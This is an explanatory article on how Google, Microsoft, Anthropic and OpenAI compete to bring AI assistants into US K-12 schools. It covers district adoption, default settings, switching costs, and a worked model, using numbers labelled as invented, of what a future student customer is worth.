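# How Anthropic, Google and Microsoft compete to put AI assistants in schools

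## Which companies are competing for schools, and what each started with

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic make the AI assistants Gemini, Copilot and Claude, respectively. An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that runs on a large language model. All three companies now offer their assistants to schools, often free, and train teachers to use them. Much of the competition is over US K-12 schools (kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18). Google and Microsoft already had software that teachers and students there used every day, while Anthropic started with a chatbot.

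Microsoft, Anthropic and Google all made announcements for schools within one week in January 2026. On 15 January, Microsoft (2026) offered free training and credentials to teachers, new AI features at no extra cost to schools that have its education software, and a free year of premium subscriptions to college students. On 20 January, Anthropic announced a partnership with Teach For All, a network of teaching organisations, to bring Claude and training to more than 100,000 teachers and alumni in 63 countries. On 21 January, Google (2026) added features to Gemini, including free practice tests for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The same day, the Axios article *Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fight to win teachers* called the classroom the next major battleground in AI.

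### From blocking ChatGPT to writing rules for it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Students soon used it for homework, and many schools saw it as a cheating tool to block or ban. By early 2026, according to Axios, that resistance was giving way to broad acceptance that AI is here to stay, and to worry that students who avoid it will leave school unprepared.

Figures from school districts support this account, but they also show that district-wide bans were already rare in 2024. A district is the local body that runs public schools, buys their software and decides which features students get. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of school technology leaders, found that 3% of districts banned AI in 2024 and 1% in both 2025 and 2026. The share with no approach to AI changed more, falling from 40% to 19% in two years. Most of the gain was among more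 cautious districts, whose answer depends on the use case and whose share rose from 31% to 49%. The share that "embrace" AI rose from 22% to 30% and then stayed there. The share with written guidelines rose from 57% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

The 2026 figures come from 607 people who run technology for their school districts, and they may well be friendlier to AI than the teachers and parents around them. Their answers about AI's benefits are also hard to compare with those from 2025, because respondents could apparently pick only one benefit in 2025 but several in 2026. The 2025 answers add up to exactly 100%, and the 2026 answers to about 250%. If so, that change explains much of the increase in the share who saw potential in AI for tutoring students, from 7% to 46%, and in the share who thought it would prepare students for work, from 10% to 43%.

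Teachers also became more accepting of AI. In THE Journal's *Survey* (2025), 59% of educators were comfortable with students using AI for schoolwork, up from 31% the year before. But about half reported partial bans on student use in a classroom, a school or a whole district. This is compatible with CoSN's 1%, since an English teacher can forbid chatbots for essays in a district that has no ban. District guidelines also don't always reach teachers. The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* reports that only 18% of public K-12 teachers told Gallup that administrators had given them formal guidance on AI tools.

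Governments helped AI gain acceptance in schools. Tech Brew's *AI companies are making a big push into education*, from August 2025, cites a White House executive order and a large volume of state legislation that year. But acceptance was never complete, and in September 2026 New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest districts, suspended much or all student use of generative AI for a year.

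### How an assistant gets into a US classroom

A US public school rarely picks its software alone. The district signs a contract, an administrator in its technology office sets the controls, a teacher chooses a tool for the lesson, and a student uses it. A company can start with any of them, and its choice depends largely on what products it already has in schools.

A company that starts with the district has to deal with paperwork. Just over half of the districts in CoSN's survey require suppliers to provide information about safety, and 41% ask about the evidence behind a product's design. Many also check whether the product will work with their existing systems, although about a quarter do this ad hoc, and one respondent complained of supervisors who bought technology and "did not do any research". The company may also have to negotiate privacy terms separately with every district. OpenAI's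 *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) describes how OpenAI shortened that step. It signed a standard data privacy agreement for 16 states, and a district in any of them can adopt those terms without negotiating its own.

A company whose software the district already has can go to the administrator instead. Google or Microsoft can add an assistant to a product under contract, and the district then only has to decide whether to leave it on. The default matters a good deal because it determines what students get if nobody changes the setting. In August 2026 Google made Gemini available to K-12 students of all ages, though schools had not sought a chatbot. Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that schools were wrestling with whether to permit it.

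A teacher can bring a company's AI assistant into a school without help from the district office. OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) describes how. A teacher proves to an outside verification firm that they work at a US school, sets up a free workspace and invites colleagues. Later the district can claim its internet domain, which brings those teachers into one account that the district controls. By then, OpenAI is negotiating with a district whose staff already use ChatGPT.

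Students can also get an account without their school signing anything, and may have one before the school has taken a position. OpenAI has a version of its chatbot for ages 13 to 17, and it places users there automatically if they give such an age or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Access is more limited during lessons. Around nine in ten districts give every middle and high school student a device that the district controls, and 58% ban personal devices during the school day or in lessons. These limits don't apply when students use their own phones in the evening.

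Companies whose software schools already use seem to be doing better at winning official adoption. According to CoSN, the share of districts with a project to give teachers AI inside an office suite, such as Gemini or Copilot, rose from 41% to 53% between 2025 and 2026. The share with a project to give teachers a stand-alone, general-purpose AI tool fell from 30% to 23%, the only kind of project on CoSN's list to decline. CoSN does not separate Gemini from Copilot, so its figures don't show whether Google or Microsoft is ahead.

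### What Google and Microsoft already had in schools

Google has by far the strongest position. It sells the Chromebook system, which runs on low-cost laptops, and supplies Workspace for Education, which includes Docs and Gmail, and Google Classroom, a learning management system in which teachers set, collect and mark work. Google (2025) counts 50 million students and educators on Chromebooks, more than 170 million users of Workspace for Education, and more than 150 million users of Classroom and a related tool, Assignments. These worldwide totals come from a sales sheet and overlap heavily, since a child who opens Classroom on a Chromebook can be counted in all three. In the US, Chromebooks made up 59% of the mobile devices shipped to schools in 2025, according to a Futuresource Consulting estimate reported by The Next Web. The estimate covers only that year's shipments, so the Chromebook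 share of devices in use may differ.

Google already led in US schools by 2017. Axios' *Google owns the classroom*, a summary of New York Times reporting from that year, reported that more than 30 million US schoolchildren, over half of all primary and secondary students, used Google's education apps. Albany CEO's *Google's Dominance in U.S. K-12 Schools Revealed* (2017) describes a survey from the same year in which 68% of educators said they used Google's productivity tools most for school, and 17% said Microsoft's. During the pandemic, the federal government sent K-12 schools $189.5 billion in relief, which Counterpoint Research's *Apple's MacBook Neo* (2026) credits with strengthening Google's position further.

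Apple had just launched a laptop at $499 for education buyers, but Counterpoint doubted that even this would displace Chromebooks on any scale soon. Schools watch prices closely, their technology staff know Google's system, and its laptops, software and management tools work together. Schools can adopt a rival chatbot more easily than a rival laptop because they can add it without replacing anything. Some districts already use competing products side by side. ListEdTech found that nearly 20% of those using Google Classroom also used another major learning management system, such as Canvas or Schoology.

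Microsoft's place in schools depends on Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams. Microsoft says its free A1 licence gives students and teachers the browser versions, while the A3 and A5 licences also let them install the apps on their own machines. It is hard to establish how many American schoolchildren have any of these licences. Foley (2026), a journalist who covers the company, reported 450 million commercial subscribers to Microsoft 365 in January 2026, with no separate figure for schools. The 17% from 2017 suggests a distant second place, but it is too old to show how far behind Microsoft is now.

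According to the same report, only 15 million of those 450 million subscriptions, about 3%, included the paid version of Copilot. Many more people used a free chat version, and schools may behave differently from businesses, but a district can have Microsoft's software on every machine without buying the assistant. The academic licence for the full Copilot costs $18 per user per month, according to Neowin's *Microsoft brings 365 Copilot to schools for $18/month*, and has been on sale since December 2025 for staff and for students aged 13 and over.

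### Anthropic and OpenAI, without a school platform

Anthropic started without a laptop, office suite or learning management system in schools, or any product made for them. Drew Bent, its education lead, told Tech Brew in August 2025 that Claude was a general-purpose tool and "was not designed for education", though students were using it for that. Anthropic's first education customers were mostly adults. Claude for Education, a version for universities, served more than 100,000 students and faculty by Anthropic's count, including those on Northeastern University's 13 campuses.

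Claude was nevertheless in K-12 schools, inside other companies' products. These include MagicSchool, a platform that Anthropic says serves 3 million educators across every US district, and Amira Learning, which teaches children to read. A district that buys either one gets Claude without signing with Anthropic, and its teachers may never notice which model wrote a lesson plan. Anthropic did not go directly to American teachers until July 2026, when it introduced a free product that EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* (2026) describes as the latest in a series of bids by technology companies for the education market.

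OpenAI made one of the earlier bids in that series, though Axios left it out of its headline. The omission is a little odd, because ChatGPT was the chatbot that schools had originally tried to block, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teachers on 19 November 2025, two months before the January announcements. It is a free workspace for staff at US K-12 schools, with privacy terms meant for schools and controls for district leaders. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has no school platform, so it lets teachers bring in lesson plans and files from Google Drive or Microsoft 365 without having to leave either. OpenAI's advantage was that people already knew ChatGPT, which it said 800 million people were using each week when the teachers' version came out.

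The first group of districts, which included Houston, Dallas and Fairfax County in Virginia, employed nearly 150,000 teachers and staff. By August 2026 OpenAI was working with more than 100 K-12 organisations in 30 states and offering free access and training to over 300,000 staff. The company does not say how many of them use the product. It had also extended the free period by a year, to June 2028.

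### Which offers reach Generation Alpha

Axios described the contest as one for Generation Alpha, the people born from about 2010 to the mid-2020s. In 2026 the oldest are around 16 and the youngest are toddlers. They make up all primary school students and most secondary students, but the oldest high school students and nearly all university students belong to the previous generation. Many of the companies' education offers therefore miss Generation Alpha or reach it only through teachers.

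| Offer | Who can use it | Contact with Generation Alpha | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for schools | K-12 students of all ages, if the school allows it | Direct | Jiang |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, academic licence | Staff, and students aged 13 and over | Direct, from 13 | Neowin |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Users aged 13 to 17, with no school involved | Direct, from 13 | OpenAI |
| Amira, which uses Claude | K-12 students learning to read | Direct, under another firm's name | Anthropic |
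| ChatGPT for Teachers | US K-12 staff | Through teachers | OpenAI |
| Claude for Teachers | US K-12 educators | Through teachers | EdSurge |
| Microsoft Elevate for Educators | Teachers and school leaders | Through teachers | Microsoft |
| Google's free AI tools for college students | University students | None | Tech Brew |
| Free year of Microsoft 365 Premium | University students | None | Microsoft |
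| Claude for Education | University students and faculty | None | Anthropic |

In 2026, only people born by 2013, roughly the oldest quarter of the generation, meet the age limit of 13. Gemini is the only assistant the companies offer under their own names that is open to younger children. In November 2026, Google said it would turn Gemini off by default in K-12 schools, so these children will get it only where an administrator turns it on.

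## Why AI companies want young users early

Companies give assistants to schools partly because today's students may become paying customers. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were making this bet, according to EMARKETER's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic bet on classrooms for future AI sales*. Tammy Wincup, chief executive of Securly, which sells student-safety software to schools, told Axios that "youth habits drive markets". Wincup believes most AI companies want to improve education but also want product loyalty.

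The bet on young users pays off only if using an assistant at school changes what people buy later. Some students would have paid for Gemini or Claude as adults anyway. The extra revenue comes from those who would otherwise have paid a rival or not paid for an assistant at all.

### Four ways early use could last

The simplest reason is habit. A student who has used the same app for six years may keep using it without considering whether another is better. Natasha Singer, a New York Times reporter who has written a book on technology companies in schools, said in Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026) that a company seeking lifelong customers does best to target either elementary school pupils or the teachers who will introduce its product to them.

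Students will press a Gemini button on a school laptop because it is there, even if they have no habit of using Gemini. But a default lasts only as long as someone keeps it in place. A student who returns a Chromebook at 18 and buys a Windows laptop will find Copilot on it. The school's default will affect that student as an adult only if using Gemini has become a habit by then, or if the next device or account has the same default. EMARKETER's *Gemini goes to school* predicts that Google's presence in K-12 classrooms will build habits, loyalty and dependence.

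Switching costs are the money, time, data or learned skill that a user loses by moving to a rival. With an assistant, the data includes saved files and the assistant's memory, which is the details it stores from earlier chats to use in later ones. Learned skill probably matters less, even though Singer said that when companies call for every child to have "AI literacy", they sometimes mean learning to use their own chatbot. People give all these assistants instructions in ordinary English, so a student who can get a decent practice quiz from Gemini can get one from Claude.

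Teachers also put work into the tools they use. Singer watched an English class in Miami whose teacher had put a marking guide into Gemini so students could check immediately whether their essays had a clear thesis and enough evidence. A teacher who has built a year of lessons this way has a good reason to keep the tool, even if a rival is slightly better. Each new class then uses the same assistant, though this does nothing to keep students using it after they leave the school.

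Leaving is hardest for a whole district. Singer said that districts call themselves Google, Microsoft or Apple districts. A district that left its main supplier would have to replace accounts, files and training at once, and perhaps laptops too. When Google briefly made AI a condition of using Search in schools, *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* (Mir, 2026) described the only alternative as having to "de-google your school".

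### Low prices first, higher prices later

*Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), by the economist Paul Klemperer, models how companies set prices when customers find it hard or expensive to leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, reviews two decades of research on the subject. In the basic model, companies offer a bargain at first and charge more once customers would lose something by leaving.

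Here is an example with invented numbers. Two companies sell equally good assistants, and each spends $10 a year to serve a user. Someone who has used one assistant for a year would lose $10 worth of time and data by switching to the other. In the second year, the rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so a user who switches would give up at least $20 in money, time and data. The first company can therefore charge up to $20, twice what it spends on service, and make a profit of $10 before anyone leaves. Both companies expect this profit, so they compete for users in the first year by cutting their prices. Leaving interest aside, they will cut them to zero, because they can recover the first year's $10 loss in the second.

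The user in this example pays $20 over two years, the same as in a market where leaving costs nothing. Farrell and Klemperer explain why customers often do worse than that. A company with many locked-in customers earns less from all of them if it lowers its price to attract new ones, so it tends to keep the price up. New companies have no old customers, so they can offer better deals. A large company can avoid this problem by charging new and old customers different prices. A free edition for schools does this, since most adults can't sign up for it.

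OpenAI's early deals with districts fit the model. Singer said OpenAI let teachers use ChatGPT Edu, which has more safeguards than the consumer version, free for about the first year. Google's record with schools shows what the later stage can look like. It gave schools unlimited free storage for years, then in 2021 announced a limit of 100 terabytes per institution, with more for those that paid. By then, many schools had years of files in Google Drive. But Google has kept the basic version of its apps free, so the later price rise can be mild.

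### What a future customer is worth

How much can a company afford to spend on a student? At most, it can spend the extra profit that it expects from that student later, in today's money:

**V = Δp · m · δ^k / (1 − ρδ)**

Here Δp is how much using the assistant at school raises the chance that the student becomes a paying customer. The yearly margin, m, is what a customer pays in a year minus what it costs to serve them, and k is the number of years until the first payment. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year, and ρ is the share of paying customers who stay from one year to the next.

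Dividing by 1 − ρδ adds up the payments from every year in which the customer might pay. The first payment is worth m · δ^k today. A year later, only a fraction ρ of customers remain and each payment is worth δ times as much today, so the second payment adds ρδ times the first. The third adds (ρδ)² times the first, and so on. The sum 1 + ρδ + (ρδ)² + … equals 1 / (1 − ρδ).

Take a 12-year-old who might start paying at 18. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let Δp be 0.05, m $100, k 6, δ 0.9 and ρ 0.8. A margin of $100 that arrives in six years is worth about $53 today, and the chance of further payments brings this to about $190. Five per cent of $190 is about $9.50. If the company spreads that sum over six school years, it can spend about $2 a year. (This is a little more than a sixth of $9.50 because most of the spending also comes later, and so the company discounts it too.)

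| Invented case | Most the company can spend per student |
|---|---|
| Starting case: Δp 0.05, first payment in 6 years, 80% of customers stay each year | $9.50 |
| School use has a larger effect: Δp 0.20 | $38 |
| The student is 6, so the first payment is 12 years away | $5 |
| The student is 17, so the first payment is a year away | $16 |
| Only 50% of customers stay each year | $4.80 |

The formula doesn't favour the youngest children. The company has to wait longer for a six-year-old to pay, so school use would have to change that child's later choices nearly twice as much as a 12-year-old's to be worth the same. Habits that form at six may be that much stronger, but no one has shown this for chatbots. A student close to 18 is worth more because they could start paying sooner, which may be one reason so many free offers are for university students.

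The result depends most on Δp, the number that companies know least about. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (June 2026) reported that 13% of Anthropic's users pay for a plan, the highest rate in the field. By that standard, 5 percentage points is a large effect for a school programme, and 20 points is more than the share of Anthropic's users who pay today. The comparison is rough because the 13% figure measures users at a single moment. Over a working life, people may be much more likely to pay for an assistant or to have an employer who does.

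The arithmetic also helps explain why companies give accounts to teachers. A high school teacher with five classes of 30 has 150 students. Suppose seeing the teacher use Claude makes each student only half a percentage point more likely to pay for it one day, a tenth of the effect in the starting case. Each student is then worth about 95 cents to the company, and all 150 are worth about $140. That would cover a good deal of use by one teacher, and next year's students would add to it. The company would also avoid the difficulties of offering a chatbot to children.

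The formula leaves out some of Google's income. Google earns money from advertising, so a former student can be worth something to it without ever buying a subscription. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, argued that this lets Google offer school products at cost or at a loss, while Apple has to make money from laptops and Microsoft from software. Google also charges schools for some services. Its education package, with device management and support, cost $30 in 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Because this income covers part of its costs, Google can afford to go into schools even if Δp is close to zero.

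EMARKETER says companies also benefit by using students' prompts and essays to improve their models. This is doubtful for the versions made for schools. Singer pointed out that OpenAI doesn't train its models on data from teachers and students who use ChatGPT Edu.

### Google's internal slides

Companies rarely say in public that they want children as future customers. But in January 2026, some of Google's internal documents became public through a federal lawsuit in which school districts, families and state attorneys general accuse social media companies of harming young people. NBC News reported on the documents. Starry Hope's *Google Sees Chromebooks in Schools as a 'Pipeline of Future Users'* describes a slide that called Google's growing presence in schools through Chromebooks, Workspace and YouTube a "pipeline of future users".

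Greenhalgh (2026), in *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'*, quotes NBC's account of two other presentations. One, from November 2020, suggested that children who got used to Google's products at school would keep using them as adults, and included the line "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." The other, undated, invited its audience to imagine parents asking their children why they weren't watching more YouTube, and schools moving money from textbooks to YouTube subscriptions.

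Google replied that the documents mischaracterize its work. McCarty reports in *The Nefarious Reason Why Google Wants Schools to Give Your Child a Chromebook* that Google told The Verge it does not market YouTube directly to schools and that administrators control how schools use it. The Verge also found that the best-known line, which appeared on a slide, came from a 2017 New York Times article.

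The line about loyalty is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed, because it began as a newspaper's account of why technology companies want to be in schools, and an employee who quotes such an account isn't necessarily setting out a plan. Still, someone at Google thought it worth showing to colleagues. The "pipeline" phrase is better evidence of what Google wanted, because no one has traced it to an outside source. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and education consultant, went further, telling NBC that for these companies learning is "just the cover" for winning customers. The slides don't establish that, since a company can want both to help students and to keep them as customers. They also don't show whether the pipeline works, and the one slide with a date is older than Gemini.

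### Earlier technology companies in schools

Apple's history suggests that success in schools can be worth little. In 1983 Apple gave a computer to each of roughly 9,000 schools in California, and its machines were common in American classrooms for the rest of the decade. By the time the children who learned on them grew up, most computer buyers chose machines with Microsoft's software, and by the late 1990s Apple had only a few per cent of the market. Apple might have sold even fewer computers without its schools programme, but any loyalty the programme created mattered much less to buyers than lower prices and the software they used at work.

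Apple didn't keep its share of the school market either. Its iPads and laptops made up about half of the mobile devices shipped to US schools in 2013, according to a report quoted by OSnews. Within about three years they fell to third place, behind Chromebooks and Windows devices. Chromebook sales grew tenfold between 2012 and 2013, and the operating system was free for schools and laptop makers. Microsoft then copied parts of Google's approach, and by 2017 its partners were selling laptops to schools from $189. Schools evidently switch when a rival is cheap enough, although they had less to lose before most of their work moved into online accounts.

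Google also won schools through teachers. A 2017 New York Times article, quoted in Boykis's newsletter Normcore Tech, describes how Google enlisted teachers to promote its products to other schools and tested products with them, in effect bypassing senior district officials. The Tech Transparency Project traces this approach to a pilot at Google's headquarters in November 2006. Google expected each teacher it certified there to lead at least three training activities for other educators nearby. Esther Wojcicki, a teacher and Google consultant who helped design the programme, told teachers to have students open Gmail accounts, and to create dummy accounts if the district blocked email.

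The Tech Transparency Project compares this with Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which put vending machines in schools in the 1990s to win customers for life. It quotes a former Google employee, Vijay Koduri, who said technology companies know that an early start makes a platform more likely to become "a lifelong habit". Fortune (2017) wrote that students tend to stick with the kind of computer they learn on. They may be right, but nobody seems to have published a study that tracks which laptops students buy after using one at school.

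Teenagers' choice of phone is a crude check on whether using a company's products at school makes students loyal to it. Google has long led in US schools, yet close to nine in ten US teenagers had an iPhone in 2025 rather than a phone that runs Google's Android system, according to surveys by the investment bank Piper Sandler. Many of them surely use Google Search or Gmail on those iPhones, though, which earns Google money. If school creates loyalty, it may be to particular services and not to everything else the company sells.

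A company can also gain from schools without winning any customers. From about 2012, Google and Microsoft helped fund a campaign to teach children to code. The companies said they couldn't find enough engineers, but Singer thinks they mainly gained goodwill, and does not know how much the campaign helped them hire. Giving schools free AI could earn companies similar goodwill.

### Evidence from groceries and search engines

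The best evidence that early experience can shape later purchases comes from research on grocery shopping. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) used purchase records for about 38,000 American households, and a survey of where their members had lived, to study those that had moved between states. The most popular brand of coffee or mayonnaise differs from state to state. People who move find the same shops, prices and advertising as their new neighbours, so if they still buy different brands, their past experience is the likely reason.

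When people moved to a new state, about 60% of the difference in brand purchases between their old state and the new one disappeared immediately. Half of the remaining 40% took more than 20 years to fade, and experiences from 50 years earlier still had a measurable effect. The researchers concluded that brand preferences explain 40% of the variation in market shares between places and give established brands a lasting advantage over new ones.

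Suppose that AI assistants followed the same pattern, and that 50% of graduates of Google schools used Gemini, compared with 20% of other graduates (both shares are invented). The gap of 30 percentage points would fall to 12 when both groups started work at the same company, and to about 6 after 20 years. The school would have a lasting effect even though most of its influence disappeared when its graduates started work. With assistants, the effect would probably fade faster. Mayonnaise hardly changes in 20 years, so people have little reason to reconsider their brand, whereas an assistant can fall behind its rivals in months.

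Search engines are closer to chatbots, and a field experiment has separated the effect of defaults from other reasons people stay with one. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) studied desktop internet users. When Google users had to actively choose a search engine, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, so the effort of changing a setting had not kept most of them with Google. The researchers also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks. These users came to think better of Bing, and 33% preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many people never changed it back.

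The last result gives the companies a reason to want their products to be the default, since some people will use whichever product they are given. Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 on deals that made it the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against it.

But the two-week trial makes lasting lock-in look less likely. A third of participants were ready to leave a search engine they had probably used for years, though the share among all Google users could be lower, because people who accept money to try Bing may be more open to it than most. A graduate who used Gemini at school and joins a company that provides Copilot goes through a similar but much longer trial. The result is also encouraging for Anthropic, because people who have never tried Claude may underrate it. Giving teachers free accounts could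 correct that, even if it doesn't make them loyal.

### How easily students can change assistants

AI assistants look easier to leave than almost anything schools have bought before. A user can open a rival's website and type the same question, often for free, and can keep using both. Evans (2026) wrote in July 2026 that the leading labs overtake one another every month or two and that none has a lasting lead, so a student who learned on the best assistant of 2026 may find several better ones by graduation. Fortune also reported a measurable spike in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026.

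If students switch this readily, Δp is small and so is ρ, the share of customers who stay each year. The company may then get back very little of what it spends on schools.

A common argument is that assistants are becoming harder to leave as they learn more about their users. An assistant that remembers which maths topics a student finds hard, or that can search five years of class notes, gives more useful answers than an equally capable rival without that information. Starry Hope, which discloses a financial interest in Chromebook sales, counts files and learned habits among the reasons students stay with Google. EMARKETER argues that the earlier this familiarity starts, the harder it is for a rival to displace.

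Memory is a weaker barrier to switching than this suggests, because rivals have a strong reason to help people transfer it. When Anthropic extended Claude's memory feature to more paying users in October 2025, it let them import memories from another chatbot and export Claude's. Such tools help a newcomer more than they hurt it, since it has few users to lose. Much of what a school assistant stores about a student, such as trouble with fractions at 12, is also out of date by adulthood.

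Connecting an assistant to a student's files can create lock-in, but it can also reduce it, because rivals such as ChatGPT can read the same files where they are stored. A student with years of work in Google Drive has a good reason to stay with Drive, but can still ask ChatGPT about that work. Google would have a stronger hold on the student's choice of assistant if Gemini worked better with Drive than rivals could, or if Google limited rivals' access to Drive.

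### What happens to a school account at graduation

Most of what ties a student to an assistant at school is in an account that the school owns. The school decides when to close the account, and the student's files, settings and chat history can be lost with it. Graduates then have to set up a new account, and the school's assistant is no longer their default, so the company that provided it may lose them.

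Google can keep students as users after they graduate through a tool that copies their school email and Drive files into a personal Google account, if the school allows it. The school keeps control of the original account. Axios reports that schools or companies sometimes encourage graduates to "convert" their school accounts to personal ones, at which point the legal protections for student data can disappear. Graduates can also download their files and take them to another company, but that is more work, and some documents change format.

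Students can copy email and files from a school Google account to a personal one, which makes Google the easiest choice for anyone who wants to keep their schoolwork. This does less for Gemini, because students' chats apparently aren't copied. Graduates may have a habit of using Gemini, but in their personal account it has to build up information about them again. Those who don't care about keeping their schoolwork can start afresh with any company.

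Many graduates go on to university, where they get another institutional account and often another assistant, so they may not pay for one until they are about 22. In the invented example, moving the first payment from 18 to 22 cuts the value of a 12-year-old user from $9.50 to about $6.20, even if university doesn't weaken the habit. A company can protect some of that value by giving students their own free subscription when they leave school, as Microsoft does with its free year for college students. Students can later start paying for that account without moving any files.

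## Google: Gemini added to software schools already use

A US school district whose teachers and students already have Google accounts can start using Gemini for free, without a new contract, login or laptop. Google calls the school version of its chatbot Gemini for Education. Schools also get NotebookLM, which uses documents that a user uploads to answer questions and create quizzes, flashcards or podcast-style discussions. A third product, Gemini in Classroom, puts both inside Google Classroom. Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook on 16 July 2026, according to its *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026), but it remains a separate product.

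### From a district's licence to a student's button

Every active user in a district's Google domain needs a licence for Education Fundamentals, the free edition of Workspace for Education, so students and staff already have one. Google's *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026) lists Gemini and NotebookLM as part of every edition, free of charge. Both are "core services", so the terms a district accepted for Gmail and Docs apply to them too. Under those terms, human reviewers don't read users' chats and Google doesn't train its models on them.

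Core status can affect whether schools are able to give students access to a service. According to LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a web page from a regional centre that supports schools in New York State, students there lost access in March 2025 to Google services outside the core, such as YouTube, Translate and Google Earth, because these services don't comply with the state's law on student data. Gemini became a core service in every edition the next month. If it hadn't, New York schools would probably have had to block it for students as well.

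Each account also has an age label. In K-12 districts, Google treats everyone, including teachers, as under 18 unless an administrator marks them as older. Teachers whose district forgets to do this get the children's version, which has stricter content rules and begins with an introduction to using AI responsibly. The first time a user asks a factual question, Gemini automatically checks its answer against Google Search. People under 18 also can't use Gemini inside Docs, Slides or Gmail, whatever edition their school has.

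According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, an administrator can then turn Gemini on for everyone or only for some groups, such as high school students and staff. The setting is in the Generative AI menu of the district's admin console, and a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect. Students see Gemini in Classroom only if its separate switch is on and the district has also turned on Gemini, NotebookLM or both.

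If all the Gemini features are turned on, a student who signs in to Classroom finds a Gemini tab. It offers ready-made prompts based on assignments, and notebooks that hold the class's materials. Each assignment also has a "Learn with Gemini" button. The student can use the same school login on Gemini's own website. University students got the tab first. Google extended it to students of all ages in August 2026, which led to a dispute with schools.

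### How access widened from teenagers to all ages

Google let teenagers use Gemini on personal accounts from November 2023, but kept it off their school accounts while it collected feedback and built more controls. In June 2024, as THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* reported, it made Gemini available on school accounts to US students aged 13 and over. Administrators could turn it on or off.

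In April 2025 Google brought Gemini and NotebookLM under its education terms for all editions. Both were off by default for new K-12 customers and on for new universities, according to Google's *NotebookLM and the Gemini app are now Core Services* (2025). Existing customers kept their settings.

Google reversed this policy within three months. In a notice that LHRIC reproduced, it told existing customers that it would turn on both tools at the top level of their domains unless they opted out by 1 August 2025. Tools stayed off for any group where an administrator had already turned them off. Most of the opt-out period fell during the US summer holidays, when many school offices are short of staff.

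Google removed age limits at about the same time. It dropped the Gemini app's minimum age of 13 for education users on 20 June (Google, *The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). NotebookLM, previously for adults only, became available to all education users on 4 August and was on by default (Google, *NotebookLM is now available to all education users*, 2025).

Gemini in Classroom began as a paid product for adults. On 30 June 2025, Google made more than 30 of its tools available to users aged 18 and over in every edition, including the free one (Google, 2025). From that autumn, teachers could assign a notebook or a "Gem" to students of any age. A Gem is a version of Gemini that the teacher has set up for one purpose, such as quizzing the class. In November, Google announced a Gemini tab for university students with quizzes, flashcards, study guides and step-by-step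 help (Google, 2025), and the tab began to appear in December. From April 2026, students could also make their own notebooks from class materials in Classroom.

Google tended to offer features to adults or paying customers before giving them to children for free. This gave it time to test them, but it also meant the terms of an ordinary school account kept changing. Google's *2025 launch guide* (2025) lists more than 150 new features and resources for education from that year. Few administrators can have studied them all, so schools probably left many settings at their defaults.

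### What Google launched in January 2026

Google announced its next batch of features at Bett, an education technology fair in London. The one aimed most directly at students was a practice SAT. According to Control Alt Achieve (2026), a blog for teachers, a student only has to type "I want to take a practice SAT test" to get a full-length test from Gemini. Gemini then points out strong and weak areas, explains any answer the student doesn't understand, and can use the results to make a study plan.

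Google based Gemini's SAT practice tests on vetted material from education companies, including The Princeton Review, because a chatbot that makes up its own questions may get the difficulty wrong or write a question with two correct answers. Walport (2026) wrote in *Prep for the SAT with practice tests in Gemini* that the material therefore "more closely resembles" the real test, but gave no figures on how well practice scores predict real ones.

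The timing of the SAT also suits Google, because most students take it in their last two years of high school, shortly before they lose their school accounts and can start paying for an assistant. Google soon added similar practice tests in India for the JEE Main, an engineering entrance exam, with material from PhysicsWallah and Careers360. These are available on personal accounts as well as school ones, so students can keep using them after they leave school.

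The January launch also connected NotebookLM to Gemini. NotebookLM is good at staying within a set of documents, while Gemini can make more kinds of things, including web pages, images and videos. A student with a notebook of readings on the French Revolution can now ask Gemini to turn them into an interactive timeline, without uploading them again.

Through a partnership with Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, Google put Gemini into another organisation's product. *Collaborating with Khan Academy to build the best AI tools for learners* (Gomes, 2026) described a Writing Coach that takes students through outlining, drafting and revising an essay without writing it for them. Teachers can choose the full interactive version or one that gives only feedback. The tool covers persuasive, expository and literary essays, and was available in the US for grades 7 to 12, with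 a trial version for grades 5 and 6. A Reading Coach, planned for later in 2026, would ask students questions as they read and report to the teacher on how they did.

Khan Academy's chief executive, Sal Khan, said school district leaders were struggling to help older students who had fallen behind, especially in reading and language arts, according to Bellwether, an education consultancy. In addition to Google providing its model, six of its engineers worked with Khan Academy for six months from March 2026, Carter (2026) reported in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*. By the new school year, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, could draw diagrams for maths and science problems and adjust the lesson when a student dragged a corner or a line. Google's charitable arm also gave Khan Academy a grant.

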